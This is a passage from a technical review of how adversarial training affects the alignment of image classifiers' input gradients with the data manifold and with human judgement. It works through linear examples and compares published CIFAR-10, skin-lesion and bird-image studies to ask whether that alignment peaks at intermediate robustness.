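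Much the same reasoning applies to adversarial training with a small ℓ2 radius ε. To first order, the worst perturbation raises the loss by ε times the length of the loss gradient, which is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the lengths of its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Because of the square root, this penalty doesn't split into separate penalties on a and b, but lowering b still reduces it without reducing ordinary accuracy.

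This argument assumes that a network can adjust its on-manifold and off-manifold behaviour independently. Srinivas and colleagues don't prove this for deep networks, but they point out that it holds for linear models. A linear model's gradient is its weight vector w. If the data lie on a flat surface through the origin and training penalises ‖w‖², then the best w is a weighted sum of training images, so it lies on the surface too. Adding anything orthogonal to the surface would lengthen w without changing any training output.

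Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for a simple neural network. They trained only the first of its two layers, on data confined to a flat surface. Because every training image has a zero component orthogonal to the surface, gradient descent never changes the orthogonal part of the weights, which stays at its random starting value. If ℓ of the d dimensions are orthogonal to the surface and k of the m hidden units are active at an image, then with high probability the orthogonal part of the gradient there has length at least

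√( kℓ / (2md) )

On this account, some of the noise in an ordinary classifier's gradient would be left over from its random starting weights. This also fits Bordt and colleagues' observation that gradients quickly become more aligned with the manifold early in training, since learning adds on-manifold gradient while the leftover noise stays the same size.

Melamed and colleagues also show that a penalty on the squared weights removes the leftover orthogonal weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies these weights by 1 − ηλ, and the data do not restore them. If ηλ is 0.001, then 5,000 steps reduce them to about 0.7% of their starting size. In experiments with a three-layer network, the researchers instead used smaller starting weights. Attacks orthogonal to the data then needed larger perturbations to succeed, while attacks within the data subspace were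 almost unaffected. This is good evidence that training data don't counteract the removal of off-manifold gradient, although the experiments used small networks and data on flat surfaces.

Srinivas and colleagues' linear argument has a gap where they extend it from the manifold to the distractor. They claim a linear model gives no weight to an input that is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus the room lighting, and a second records the lighting alone. If the label depends only on the object, the lighting pixel is uncorrelated with it. But the best linear rule subtracts the lighting pixel from the first, which gives the lighting pixel substantial weight.

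There is also some evidence that off-manifold robustness lowers clean accuracy in practice. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a trend in which adversarial examples with larger tangential components have lower loss. It concludes that examples with large normal components distort the decision boundary, and it adjusts the perturbation limit for each example according to its tangential component. This adjustment would have little benefit if off-manifold robustness didn't lower clean accuracy. However, the trend in the loss is weak evidence that it does, because a high loss could just mean that the network is still easy to attack in the normal directions.

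### A linear example in which alignment peaks

The penalty argument gives an order of events, in which off-manifold gradient disappears before on-manifold gradient. To see whether a fall in alignment follows, consider an invented model with three input directions. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the published studies. The model chooses weights w to minimise

½ Σ aᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)² + λ‖w‖²

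Here wᵢ* is the weight that fits the training data best without a penalty, and aᵢ is the variance of the data in direction i. A large aᵢ makes it costly to move away from wᵢ*. Setting the derivative to zero gives aᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*) + 2λwᵢ = 0, and so

wᵢ = aᵢ wᵢ* / (aᵢ + 2λ)

Let a = (4, 0.25, 0.01) and w* = (1, 1, 2). The first two directions lie on the manifold. The third lies off it and contains only a little noise, which happens to correlate with the training labels. The unpenalised fit therefore gives it a weight of 2, although the true direction is (1, 1, 0).

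The last column below assumes Gaussian inputs with these variances and a two-class task in which the true direction determines the label.

| 2λ | Weights | Cosine with true direction | Tangent fraction | New examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00, 2.00) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 3.1% |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 0.96, 1.00) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | (0.98, 0.71, 0.18) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.1% |
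| 1 | (0.80, 0.20, 0.02) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 5.8% |
| 10 | (0.29, 0.02, 0.00) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 7.1% |

The cosine with the true direction peaks near 2λ = 0.1 and then falls, but the tangent fraction never falls. By the identity above, relative off-manifold robustness keeps improving throughout. This improvement explains why the cosine rises, because the spurious third weight disappears, but not why it then falls.

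The decline comes from the second direction. A weight drops to half of its unpenalised value when 2λ equals the variance in its direction, so the third weight halves when 2λ is 0.01, the second at 0.25 and the first only at 4. The penalty removes low-variance directions first, whether or not they lie on the manifold, so once the noise is gone it starts to remove real signal that has low variance. If both true directions had a variance of 4, their weights would shrink together, and the cosine would rise to nearly 1 and stay there. A peak therefore requires data in which some of the real signal has much lower variance than the rest.

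Training with input noise gives the same curve in this model because, with squared error, adding noise of variance σ² is equivalent to setting 2λ = σ². The peak would therefore lie near σ = 0.32.

The model doesn't reproduce the steep loss of accuracy in the published CIFAR-10 sweeps. Even with an extremely strong penalty, it misclassifies only about 7% of new examples, because the first direction is enough to classify most of them. A ten-class task probably depends more on fine distinctions, which could explain the difference. Optimisation may also have failed in the deep networks, which can't happen in a linear model with an exact solution.

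### Is there real signal in low-variance directions?

Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, as the example requires. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies most, account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. The last 5% is spread over the other 2,856 of the 3,072 dimensions. These figures don't measure how much of that 5% helps to identify the object.

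*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) defines on-manifold and off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of their usefulness. A later version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argues that when high-variance features can't separate the classes, robustness depends on subtle low-variance ones, which gradient descent learns slowly. If this is right, a strong uniform penalty could remove features that the classifier needs. The paper's off-manifold directions would then include some that belong to the signal manifold of Srinivas and colleagues.

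The other end of the example, where λ is large and the weights keep almost nothing but the first direction, also has a counterpart in deep networks. The abstract of *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* describes earlier findings that robust training aligns gradients with a small set of principal variations in the data. These findings don't show that the discarded directions were informative.

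### A rival account of the rise

Alignment can also rise even if the data has no manifold structure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses two Gaussian classes whose spread differs between directions. A standard classifier relies heavily on directions with little spread, because even a small difference between the classes is reliable there. But an ℓ2 attacker can cross that difference with a small perturbation, so robust training shifts weight away from those directions. The paper proves that, in the worst case over possible class means, the gradient can then make a smaller angle with the line connecting the two classes.

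Training with noise turns the gradient toward the line between the class means. Suppose the difference between the means is (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The Bayes optimal gradient is then proportional to (1, 100), about 44° from that line. After training with noise of variance 1, the variances are effectively 2 and 1.01, and the angle drops to about 18°. More noise would reduce it further.

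The name "Bayes-aligned" does not fit this account well. In the Gaussian model, the standard classifier already has the Bayes optimal gradient for clean data, so any robust training moves the gradient away from it. If people find the line between the classes more recognisable than the Bayes optimal gradient, perceptual alignment improves as the classifier's gradient moves further from that optimum.

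In the three-direction example, whether similarity peaks depends on the reference direction. If the labels are +1 and −1 and equally common, the difference between the class means is proportional to (4, 0.25, 0.02), which is each variance multiplied by its unpenalised weight. The cosine with that vector rises across the five penalties, from 0.44 to 0.62, 0.83, 0.98 and 1.00. When the true direction is the reference instead, the similarity of the same five models peaks at an intermediate penalty. A fall in similarity therefore counts as a fall in alignment only if the choice of reference is justified.

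### Measurements that would separate the causes

The most useful measurement on real networks is the tangent fraction at every strength, especially beyond the peak in score similarity. If the tangent fraction fell along with score similarity, the off-manifold part of the gradient would be growing again, and off-manifold robustness could explain both the rise and the fall. If the tangent fraction stayed high, the fall in score similarity would have to come from a change in the gradient's direction within the tangent space.

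Srinivas and colleagues could estimate the fraction from the sensitivities they already have. Let R be the mean squared off-manifold response divided by the mean squared on-manifold response, for perturbations of equal and small length. Then

tangent fraction = 1 / √( 1 + R(d − k)/k )

For their CIFAR-10 autoencoder, (d − k)/k is 23, so a tangent fraction of 0.9 would require the typical off-manifold response to be about a tenth of the on-manifold one. Because their perturbations were fairly large, it would be better to measure the gradient's projection directly.

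To test for lost signal, a researcher could project both the gradient and the reference onto the tangent space, compute their cosine there, and record how much of the gradient's squared length lies in low-variance tangent directions. In the linear example, the second direction's share of the tangent part falls from 50% without a penalty to 35% at the peak, 6% at 2λ = 1 and less than 1% at 2λ = 10. A similar pattern in a deep network would support the explanation if those directions are informative. To check whether they are, the researcher could remove them from the images and retrain a weakly robust network, whose accuracy should drop if they carry real signal.

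Autoencoders lose fine texture, which could distort all of these results. If a network stopped using that texture, its gradient would appear more tangential, even though the network might have lost real signal. Repeating the measurements with several autoencoder sizes would show whether the tangent fraction stays high because the gradient has lost noise or because the estimated manifold omits part of the signal.

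## Does alignment with the data manifold also peak and decline?

The sweeps that compare gradients with data geometry don't show alignment falling when robust training is strong. This is weaker evidence against a peak than it seems, because some of the studies tested only two or three training strengths, and others measured properties that could keep improving after a classifier had started to lose real signal.

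### How far adversarial examples land from the manifold

In 2019, four years before Srinivas and colleagues reported a peak, Kim and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. For each dataset they also trained a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder whose rebuilt images have to fool a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. If π(x) is the image that comes out when x goes in, then

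d(x) = ‖x − π(x)‖₂

is small for images that the VAE-GAN can rebuild well, and they used it as the distance from x to the manifold. They then attacked each classifier and computed d for the resulting adversarial examples. A gradient that points along the manifold should lead to images that the VAE-GAN can still rebuild, and a gradient that points off it should not.

For this measurement, Kim and colleagues used attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 12, regardless of how the classifier had been trained. They chose the ℓ2 norm because an ℓ2 attack keeps the direction of the gradient, while an ℓ∞ attack distorts it. They discarded attacks that failed to change the prediction, because the loss had probably saturated and left a perturbation of zero.

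They scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so their training radii have to be halved for comparison with studies that use 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Norm | Training radii, pixels from −1 to 1 | Same radii, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 | 0.05, 0.2, 0.8 |
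| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 |

On all three datasets, adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and stronger training reduced the distance further. Kim and colleagues report no reversal of this trend. They got the same results when they replaced π(x) with the closest image the decoder could produce.

In a simplified case, the manifold is flat, the original image lies on it, and π moves every point to the nearest point on it. If a perturbation has length 12 and tangent fraction t, the distance from the adversarial example to the manifold is then 12√(1 − t²). Raising t from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the distance only from 11.8 to 11.0, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers it from 8.6 to 5.2. The distance is therefore more sensitive to changes in the tangent fraction when gradients are already well aligned. If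 strong training had made such gradients much less tangential, the distance should have increased visibly.

But the radii may not have been large enough for that. The largest ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is about 2.6/255 on the usual scale, and the sweep is coarse, with only three radii per norm. The attacks also took 40 steps, so the final distance depends on gradients at points well away from the original image. An attack on a robust network might end close to a real image of another class, which the VAE-GAN would reconstruct well even if the gradient at the original image pointed mostly off the manifold.

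To explain the trend, Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little, so the shortest way across it leads off the manifold. They suggest that adversarial training removes this tilt. They tested this on two classes of points in the plane, with training radii of 0.25 and 0.5, and the larger radius removed more of the tilt.

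Removing the tilt isn't always an improvement, because low-variance directions can carry real signal, as in the previous section's linear example. A classifier that lost such signal could appear better aligned, because the VAE-GANs kept only 10 numbers per image for the digits and clothing and 128 for CIFAR-10.

### Retraining on the pixels that the gradient picks out

Kim and colleagues also ran a much finer sweep on CIFAR-10, this time to find out whether the pixels with the largest gradients matter for classification. For each adversarially trained network, they ranked the pixels of every image by the loss gradient. In the remove-and-retrain test they replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with a constant, trained new networks on the altered images, and recorded the test accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop quickly. In the keep-and-retrain test they replaced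 the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good ranking should preserve accuracy. The two scores are

remove score = (area above the accuracy curve) − (the same area for a random ranking)

keep score = (area below the accuracy curve) − (the same area for a random ranking)

Each point on an accuracy curve is the average accuracy of three retrained networks. Kim and colleagues repeated both tests with a second ranking, based on the gradient multiplied by the pixel values.

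For ℓ2 training, the radius ran from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08, which gives 21 settings. For ℓ∞ training, the stated range is 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, which would give 201. The 0.4 is probably a misprint for 0.04, which would also give 21 settings. Each radius takes 60 retrained networks (five fractions × three networks × two tests × two rankings), so 201 radii would need about 12,000 for a single attack objective. A radius of 0.4 also corresponds to 51/255 on the usual pixel scale, more than six times the common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, whereas 0.04 corresponds to about 5/255. The published plots can't confirm the misprint because they rescale every radius to lie between 0 and 1.

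Both scores rose strongly with the training radius, except for the keep score of ℓ2-trained networks when pixels were ranked by the plain gradient. Kim and colleagues don't claim a peak there. They note that ℓ2 training gives smooth, spread-out gradients while ℓ∞ training gives sparse ones, and that ℓ∞ training seems better at identifying unimportant pixels. The exception may therefore reflect how concentrated the gradient is more than how well it matches the image.

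The other curves are the best evidence so far that some measure of gradient quality keeps improving over a range of radii. Their scores also rise as test accuracy falls, a relation Kim and colleagues describe as nearly monotonic, apart from the same exception. A loss of accuracy therefore doesn't by itself lower these scores. But in the CIFAR-10 sweeps by Srinivas and colleagues, accuracy and score similarity both declined at the strong end.

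However, a small peak near the end of the grid would be easy to miss in the correlations that Kim and colleagues report. Suppose a score rises over the first 16 of 21 radii and then drops at each of the last five, but stays above its value at the 15th. Spearman's rank correlation would still be 0.95, compared with 1 for a curve that only rises. They also don't describe repeating the adversarial training, so the random variation between networks trained with the same radius is unknown. The grid may also end before a decline begins.

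The retraining scores may not measure the classifier at all. The accuracy comes from a new network, so the tests measure how much class information the selected pixels hold. Bordt and colleagues ran the remove-and-retrain test on MNIST32, their digit dataset with a fully known manifold, and included a ranking that ignores the classifier and scores each pixel by how much of a change to that pixel alone lies in the tangent space. This ranking beat every gradient-based map they tried. A rising remove score could therefore mean that gradients increasingly follow the shape of the data, even if they don't describe the network's decision more faithfully.

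The shape of the removed region can also reveal an image's class. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a horse, a new network may recognise the horse from that outline. This leakage would lower a well-aligned gradient's score in the remove test and raise it in the keep test. Since both scores mostly increased, leakage alone probably can't explain the trend, but it could distort the shape of either curve.

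### A tangent fraction at two strengths

The tangent fraction is the most direct measure of alignment with the manifold, but Bordt and colleagues measured it for only one standard and one robust network per dataset, too few to show a peak. ℓ2 adversarial training raised the fraction from 0.31 to 0.68 on MNIST32 and also raised it on the other datasets they tested.

To train the robust digit network, Bordt and colleagues drew a radius at random from 1, 4 and 8 at each gradient step, then ran a 100-step attack. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8 can turn 64 of the 1,024 pixels from black to white, which could erase much of a digit. So the value of 0.68 comes from a network that spent about a third of its training on very strong attacks. This suggests that such attacks don't necessarily ruin tangency, although the steps at radius 1 may have offset their effects.

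The same work does contain a peak in the tangent fraction, but over training time. A standard network on MNIST32 started at the chance level, quickly became more aligned, and then lost some of that alignment as it fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline. If strong training also slows learning, a robustness sweep that uses the same number of training passes at every strength may leave the most robust networks at an earlier point on this curve, where the tangent fraction is higher. Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate at large λ, so a tangent-fraction curve from their networks could stay high partly for this reason.

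Bordt and colleagues also trained a network on random labels and found that it too learned some properties of the manifold. So a network's gradients can become more tangential to the manifold even if the network has learned nothing about the true classes.

Robustness doesn't guarantee tangency either. Bordt and colleagues constructed a closed curve in d dimensions that runs parallel to the first axis for half of its length and at right angles to it for the other half. Each point's label is the sign of its first coordinate, and they left out a small gap around zero. The maximum-margin two-layer network classifies every point correctly. Its gradient always points along the first axis, so it is tangent to the curve at about half of the points and orthogonal to it at the rest, and the tangent fraction averages about one half. They used this example to show that good generalisation doesn't ensure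 alignment, but it also bears on robustness, because no other boundary could stay further from the nearest points of both classes.

### What happens as the training radius goes to zero

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a limit where the training radius goes to zero, a form of adversarial training selects a Bayes classifier with small gradients. Because the radius vanishes in this limit, the result may not describe the "Bayes-aligned" regime, despite the similarity.

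The argument is easiest to follow with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, a classifier output f(x) between 0 and 1, and the loss |f(x) − y|. For an image with label 0, the worst perturbation is the one that raises f the most, so

adversarial loss = f(x) + ( max f − f(x) )

where the maximum is over all points within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the bracket is how far f can rise nearby. For label 1 the extra term is how far f can fall. Averaging the extra terms over the data and dividing by ε gives a quantity called the nonlocal total variation, TV. With this loss, adversarial training is then the same as minimising

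ordinary loss + ε · TV

With other losses, this objective is a variant of adversarial training. For small ε, TV is close to the average size of the gradient. This size is the gradient's length for ℓ2 attacks, as in the previous section, and its ℓ1 norm (the sum of its absolute entries) for ℓ∞ attacks, because they can change every pixel value by ε at once.

Lunk and colleagues add weight decay, a penalty λ on the squared weights, and study two-layer ReLU networks as the number of training images and hidden units goes to infinity. Both ε and λ go to zero, with their ratio λ/ε approaching a positive constant α. Dividing the objective by ε and subtracting the lowest achievable loss leaves

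(loss − lowest loss)/ε + TV + (λ/ε) · (weight penalty)

As ε shrinks, the first term grows without bound unless the loss is as low as possible. The limit must therefore be a Bayes classifier. If there are several, it is one that minimizes average gradient size plus α times complexity, where complexity is the smallest weight penalty at which an infinitely wide network could compute the function.

A synthetic two-dimensional dataset illustrates the choice. In a central square, each label has a probability of 50%, so every way of dividing the square is equally accurate. Standard training produced a convoluted boundary there, while training with ℓ∞ attacks produced a short boundary with segments parallel to the axes. Training with ℓ2 attacks also produced a simpler boundary than standard training, but it was roughly diagonal.

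The theorem applies only to the small-radius end of the sweep, so it can't establish whether alignment falls at large radii. It also assumes that images have positive density throughout the input domain, which excludes data confined to a thin surface, where the question of off-manifold gradients could arise. With the cross-entropy loss, which the theorem also covers, only the log-odds of the two classes minimises the average loss, so the preference for small gradients has no effect in the limit.

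Real training sets are a long way from this limit, too. One condition is that log(n)^1.5 / (ε√n) goes to zero as the number of images n grows. Lunk and colleagues suggest ε = n^(−1/3) as a choice that works, but for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the expression is still about 6. Finally, the theorem is about the networks' outputs converging. The gradient at each image may not converge, because a ripple of negligible height can still be steep.

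### Smaller and sparser gradients

Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients over a range of radii. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, using five seeds and the same weight decay throughout. They also evaluated the robust ImageNet networks of Salman and colleagues, this time in the 50-layer version. In both sweeps, adversarially trained networks had sparser gradients with a lower average ℓ1 norm. The norm was already much lower at small radii, where accuracy was close to that of standard training. Differences between seeds were barely visible.

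A gradient can shrink without changing direction, so a smaller gradient isn't necessarily better aligned. If training eventually became excessive, one would expect the gradient norm to keep falling.

Sparsity needs more care. Lunk and colleagues first counted the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. This share rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks, so it partly repeats the result for the norm. Their second measure, Hoyer sparsity, doesn't depend on scale:

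Hoyer sparsity = ( √d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 )

This measure equals 0 if all d entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is nonzero. It also rose with the ℓ∞ training radius on both datasets, with no reported peak. The theorem doesn't explain this rise because it concerns radii that shrink to zero.

Hoyer sparsity can't measure perceptual alignment because it doesn't depend on where the entries are. Shuffling the pixels of a gradient map would destroy any picture in it but leave the sparsity the same. Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships and found a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after standard training and 0.20 after adversarial training. Pure Gaussian noise with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image would score about 0.21, close to the value after adversarial training.

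In the experiments with ℓ2 attacks, Hoyer sparsity hardly changed as the radius grew, and even decreased somewhat. Yet ℓ2 training raised the tangent fraction in the work by Bordt and colleagues and produced recognisable gradients in the CIFAR-10 pictures by Srinivas and colleagues. Alignment can evidently improve while sparsity stays flat, so neither the steady rise in sparsity under ℓ∞ training nor its slight fall under ℓ2 training is evidence about whether alignment peaks at intermediate robustness.

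Lunk and colleagues also computed gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's. This is only one image, but it suggests that some of the visible structure comes from the picture and not from the evidence for a particular class. A measure of alignment with the data manifold would still count all of that structure as alignment.

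### The directions a network accepts as a class

The measurements so far start from real images, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from noise. They followed the gradient of a class's log probability until the network was more than 90% confident in that class, and collected many such inputs for each class. They call the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class the class's perceptual manifold. It differs from the data manifold because most of its members look nothing like natural images.

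They compared 18 ready-made CIFAR-10 networks. To estimate how many directions a perceptual manifold fills, they used the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples in the j-th principal direction. A standard network's perceptual manifold filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. For the most robust networks the number fell to about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class.

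This large reduction did little to align the remaining directions with those of natural images. Salvatore and colleagues took the k leading principal directions of the natural images, enough to explain 90% of their variance, and the same number from the network's samples. They scored alignment by averaging the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, which are the angles between their best-matched directions. Standard networks scored at chance, and the most robust ones only slightly above it. When the researchers included more of the network's directions, the score rose at nearly the same rate as the random baseline.

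For standard networks, a score at chance is almost inevitable, because if the samples vary about equally in nearly every direction, the order of those directions is largely arbitrary. The low score of the most robust networks is more informative, since their samples do vary more in some directions than in others. But the measure may be too strict to detect what people notice. A few of the most robust networks' samples are recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, all from classes with unusually low-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The samples' frequency content also changed more clearly than their principal directions did. It was flat for standard networks, like that of white noise, and moved towards the pattern of natural images as robust accuracy increased, but never fully matched that pattern.

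These results don't show how gradient alignment changes with robustness alone, because the 18 networks also differ in architecture and training method, and the comparison uses the principal directions of generated samples instead of input gradients at real images. Salvatore and colleagues also order the networks by robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attacks of radius 8/255. A network trained so strongly that it gives the same answer for every image would resist every attack but be right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images, so it would appear near the weakly robust networks instead of beyond the most robust ones. A decline caused by excessive training would therefore show up as extra scatter at low robust accuracy, and only if such networks were included.

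## Does agreement with human judgement peak at an intermediate radius?

Several studies that varied the strength of robust training found the best agreement with people at an intermediate setting. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because none of these studies measured how much the result varies when the networks are retrained, and some rely on the researchers' own impressions of a few pictures. The studies also tested different things, from whether a gradient covers the right object to whether changing an image along the gradient changes what people see.

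### Saliency maps of skin lesions

The clearest description of a rise and fall comes from a paper that predates the 2023 peak, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2020). The team trained ResNet18 networks to distinguish melanoma, ordinary moles and a harmless growth called benign keratosis. They used 2,400 training photographs from HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images, at 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. They measured the training radius in the ℓ2 norm.

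To display a gradient, they took absolute values, summed the three colour channels at each pixel, capped the most extreme values and rescaled the rest from 0 to 1. The result is a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have more influence on the output.

In one photograph, the map at ε = 1 mostly marked hairs on the skin, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis. As the radius grew, the bright area moved to the lesion. Margeloiu and colleagues roughly estimate that radii of 3 to 5 give the clearest maps, and describe the maps from 8 upward as very noisy.

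They considered a map good if it was visually coherent, with the bright areas mainly on the lesion rather than the surrounding skin. They judged this themselves, without independent raters, on example images that the networks had classified correctly. They didn't use a numerical score because they considered the available measures unsuitable for adversarially trained networks.

Their descriptions of the maps at high ε also differ. In another set of examples, they describe the maps at ε = 9 as somewhat noisy but still aligned with the lesion. So the decline may be extra speckle on maps that still mark the right region, rather than a loss of alignment.

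The best radius also varied between images. At ε = 4 the map was fairly clear for three of four photographs and noisy for the fourth, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best radius. But when they trained several networks that differed only in random seed, the maps for the same photograph changed noticeably. The noisy map at ε = 4 could therefore be due to the seed. Training networks with several seeds at each radius would show whether the best radius for a given image stays the same.

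Two other kinds of map point to different radii. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. It worked well at ε = 4.5 but gave incoherent maps at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer using their gradients, looked best at 1.5. Neither is an input gradient, so neither tests perceptual alignment directly. Still, one would expect such an erratic pattern if differences between training runs were large compared with the effect of the radius.

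Margeloiu and colleagues also took a network trained at ε = 3 and gave its later layers some standard training with a very small learning rate. The maps became less noisy than those of the original robust network. When they retrained the last three of the five groups of layers, accuracy also rose by 3%. This could mean that the later layers had been too robust, or that the network hadn't finished learning, since they had chosen the number of passes and the learning rate for standard training and kept them for every radius.

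### Expert gaze on birds

With eye tracking, the comparison doesn't depend on the researchers' taste. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) used CUB-GHA, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of birds with maps of where experts looked while identifying them. For each network, they measured the overlap between the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients and the 5% that drew the most gaze. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 5%.

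| Training strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ℓ2 training, top 5% overlap | 33.42 | 32.92 | 33.52 | 34.22 | 31.83 |
| Plain ℓ2 training, top 10% overlap | 41.81 | 41.11 | 40.89 | 42.05 | 39.84 |
| Gaze-weighted training, top 5% overlap | 33.42 | 35.07 | 38.74 | 42.63 | 50.62 |

With plain ℓ2 training, the top-5% overlap is highest at a strength of 1, but it is only 0.80 points above the standard network's. It then falls 2.39 points by a strength of 5. For the top 10%, the rise is 0.24 points and the drop is 2.21.

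Gong and colleagues give no error bars for these figures. If the overlap varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each figure averages all 5,790 test images, the standard error is roughly 0.26 points. The drop is much larger than that, but the rise in the top-10% figure is smaller. Retraining the networks would add an unknown amount of variation. The results look more like a flat curve with a fall at the end than like a peak, and Gong and colleagues conclude that plain ℓ2 training doesn't help align the maps with human attention.

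For the last row of the table, Gong and colleagues used the gaze maps to shape the training perturbations, and the overlap rose by 17 points. This shows that the measure can detect a large improvement. It isn't evidence about robustness in general, because the training used the human data that the gradients are then compared with.

The curve is probably flat because the experts concentrated on particular parts, such as the head, while the standard network's gradients covered the whole bird. A gradient could come to look much more like a bird without concentrating more on the head. The range of strengths may also be narrow. Gong and colleagues scaled their images to unit standard deviation, and a perturbation of length 5 spread over all 602,112 values of a 448-by-448 colour image changes a typical value by only about 0.6% of a standard deviation. Even the strongest setting may therefore be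 far too weak to make the network excessively robust.

### Finding the bird

Outlines that people draw around objects provide another standard. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks trained only on species labels could also locate the bird. They estimated a box around the bird from each network's heatmap and counted it as correct if it shared with the annotated box more than half of the area that the two covered together.

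They trained ResNet50 networks on CUB, the set of bird photographs that CUB-GHA is based on. The last column below is the second column of results divided by the third.

| Training radius | Box correct | Box and species correct | Species correct | Box correct among correctly identified birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.37% | 50.00% | 81.12% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.93% | 61.03% | 78.69% | 77.6% |
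| 1 | 74.55% | 55.89% | 75.88% | 73.7% |
| 2 | 69.93% | 50.10% | 70.02% | 71.6% |

Localisation improves by almost 18 points at the smallest radius, then falls by 8 points by the largest. With a test set of this size, random variation between images would give each figure a standard error of only about half a point, so the choice of test images alone doesn't explain the fall. This is the best numerical evidence for an intermediate optimum among the studies that use human annotations, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. They also don't state the norm or pixel scale of the radii, so the location of the optimum can't be compared with other studies.

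The score in the column that requires both answers to be right fell from 61.03% to 50.10%, partly because accuracy fell. If localisation among correctly identified birds had stayed at 77.6%, the score would have fallen only to 54.3%. Poorer localisation accounts for the rest, a bit more than a third of the drop.

To give a good bounding box, a heatmap has to reach the bird's beak, tail and feet, but to match the gaze map it has to concentrate on the parts that distinguish species. If stronger training narrowed the gradient to the most informative parts, localisation would get worse while the overlap with gaze improved. The difference between the two requirements may partly explain why robust training improved localisation much more than gaze overlap on the same kind of photograph, although the networks and attacks also differed.

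In the bird experiment, accuracy and localisation fell together. In another sweep, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Gong and colleagues found that a score called DiffROAR began to fall while accuracy held. DiffROAR needs no human data. It compares how well new networks learn after the researchers remove the pixels with the largest or the smallest gradients, and a higher score means that the ranking better separates useful pixels from useless ones.

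For attacks that limit the perturbation patch by patch, the score rose from 1.81 for standard training to 2.57 at a strength of 0.1, then fell to 1.32 at 0.5 and 0.40 at 1. Between 0.1 and 0.5 the score nearly halved, while accuracy rose slightly from 86.83% to 87.57%. For ℓ∞ attacks, the score fell from 2.95 at a radius of 0.01 to 1.97 at 0.10, and accuracy fell from 90.46% to 78.85%. Each score averages 27 measurements, but Gong and colleagues don't report the spread. The decline conflicts with related retraining tests by Kim and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where most scores kept rising with the radius.

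### Low radii and high noise levels

Aggarwal and colleagues were mainly interested in how little robust training is needed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on street-view photographs of house numbers (SVHN), with ℓ∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Judging by eye, they found that the gradients aligned well with the image at all four radii, while the standard network's gradients looked like a noisy version of the image.

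On CIFAR-10, the network trained at radius 1/255 classified 90.95% of clean images correctly, about the same as the standard network's 90.88%. Under attacks of radius 8/255, its accuracy was 4.53%, compared with 47.37% for the network trained at that radius. Visible alignment therefore doesn't require much robustness. The rise in alignment may be nearly complete by 1/255, in which case a sweep that starts at a larger radius could show only a plateau or a decline.

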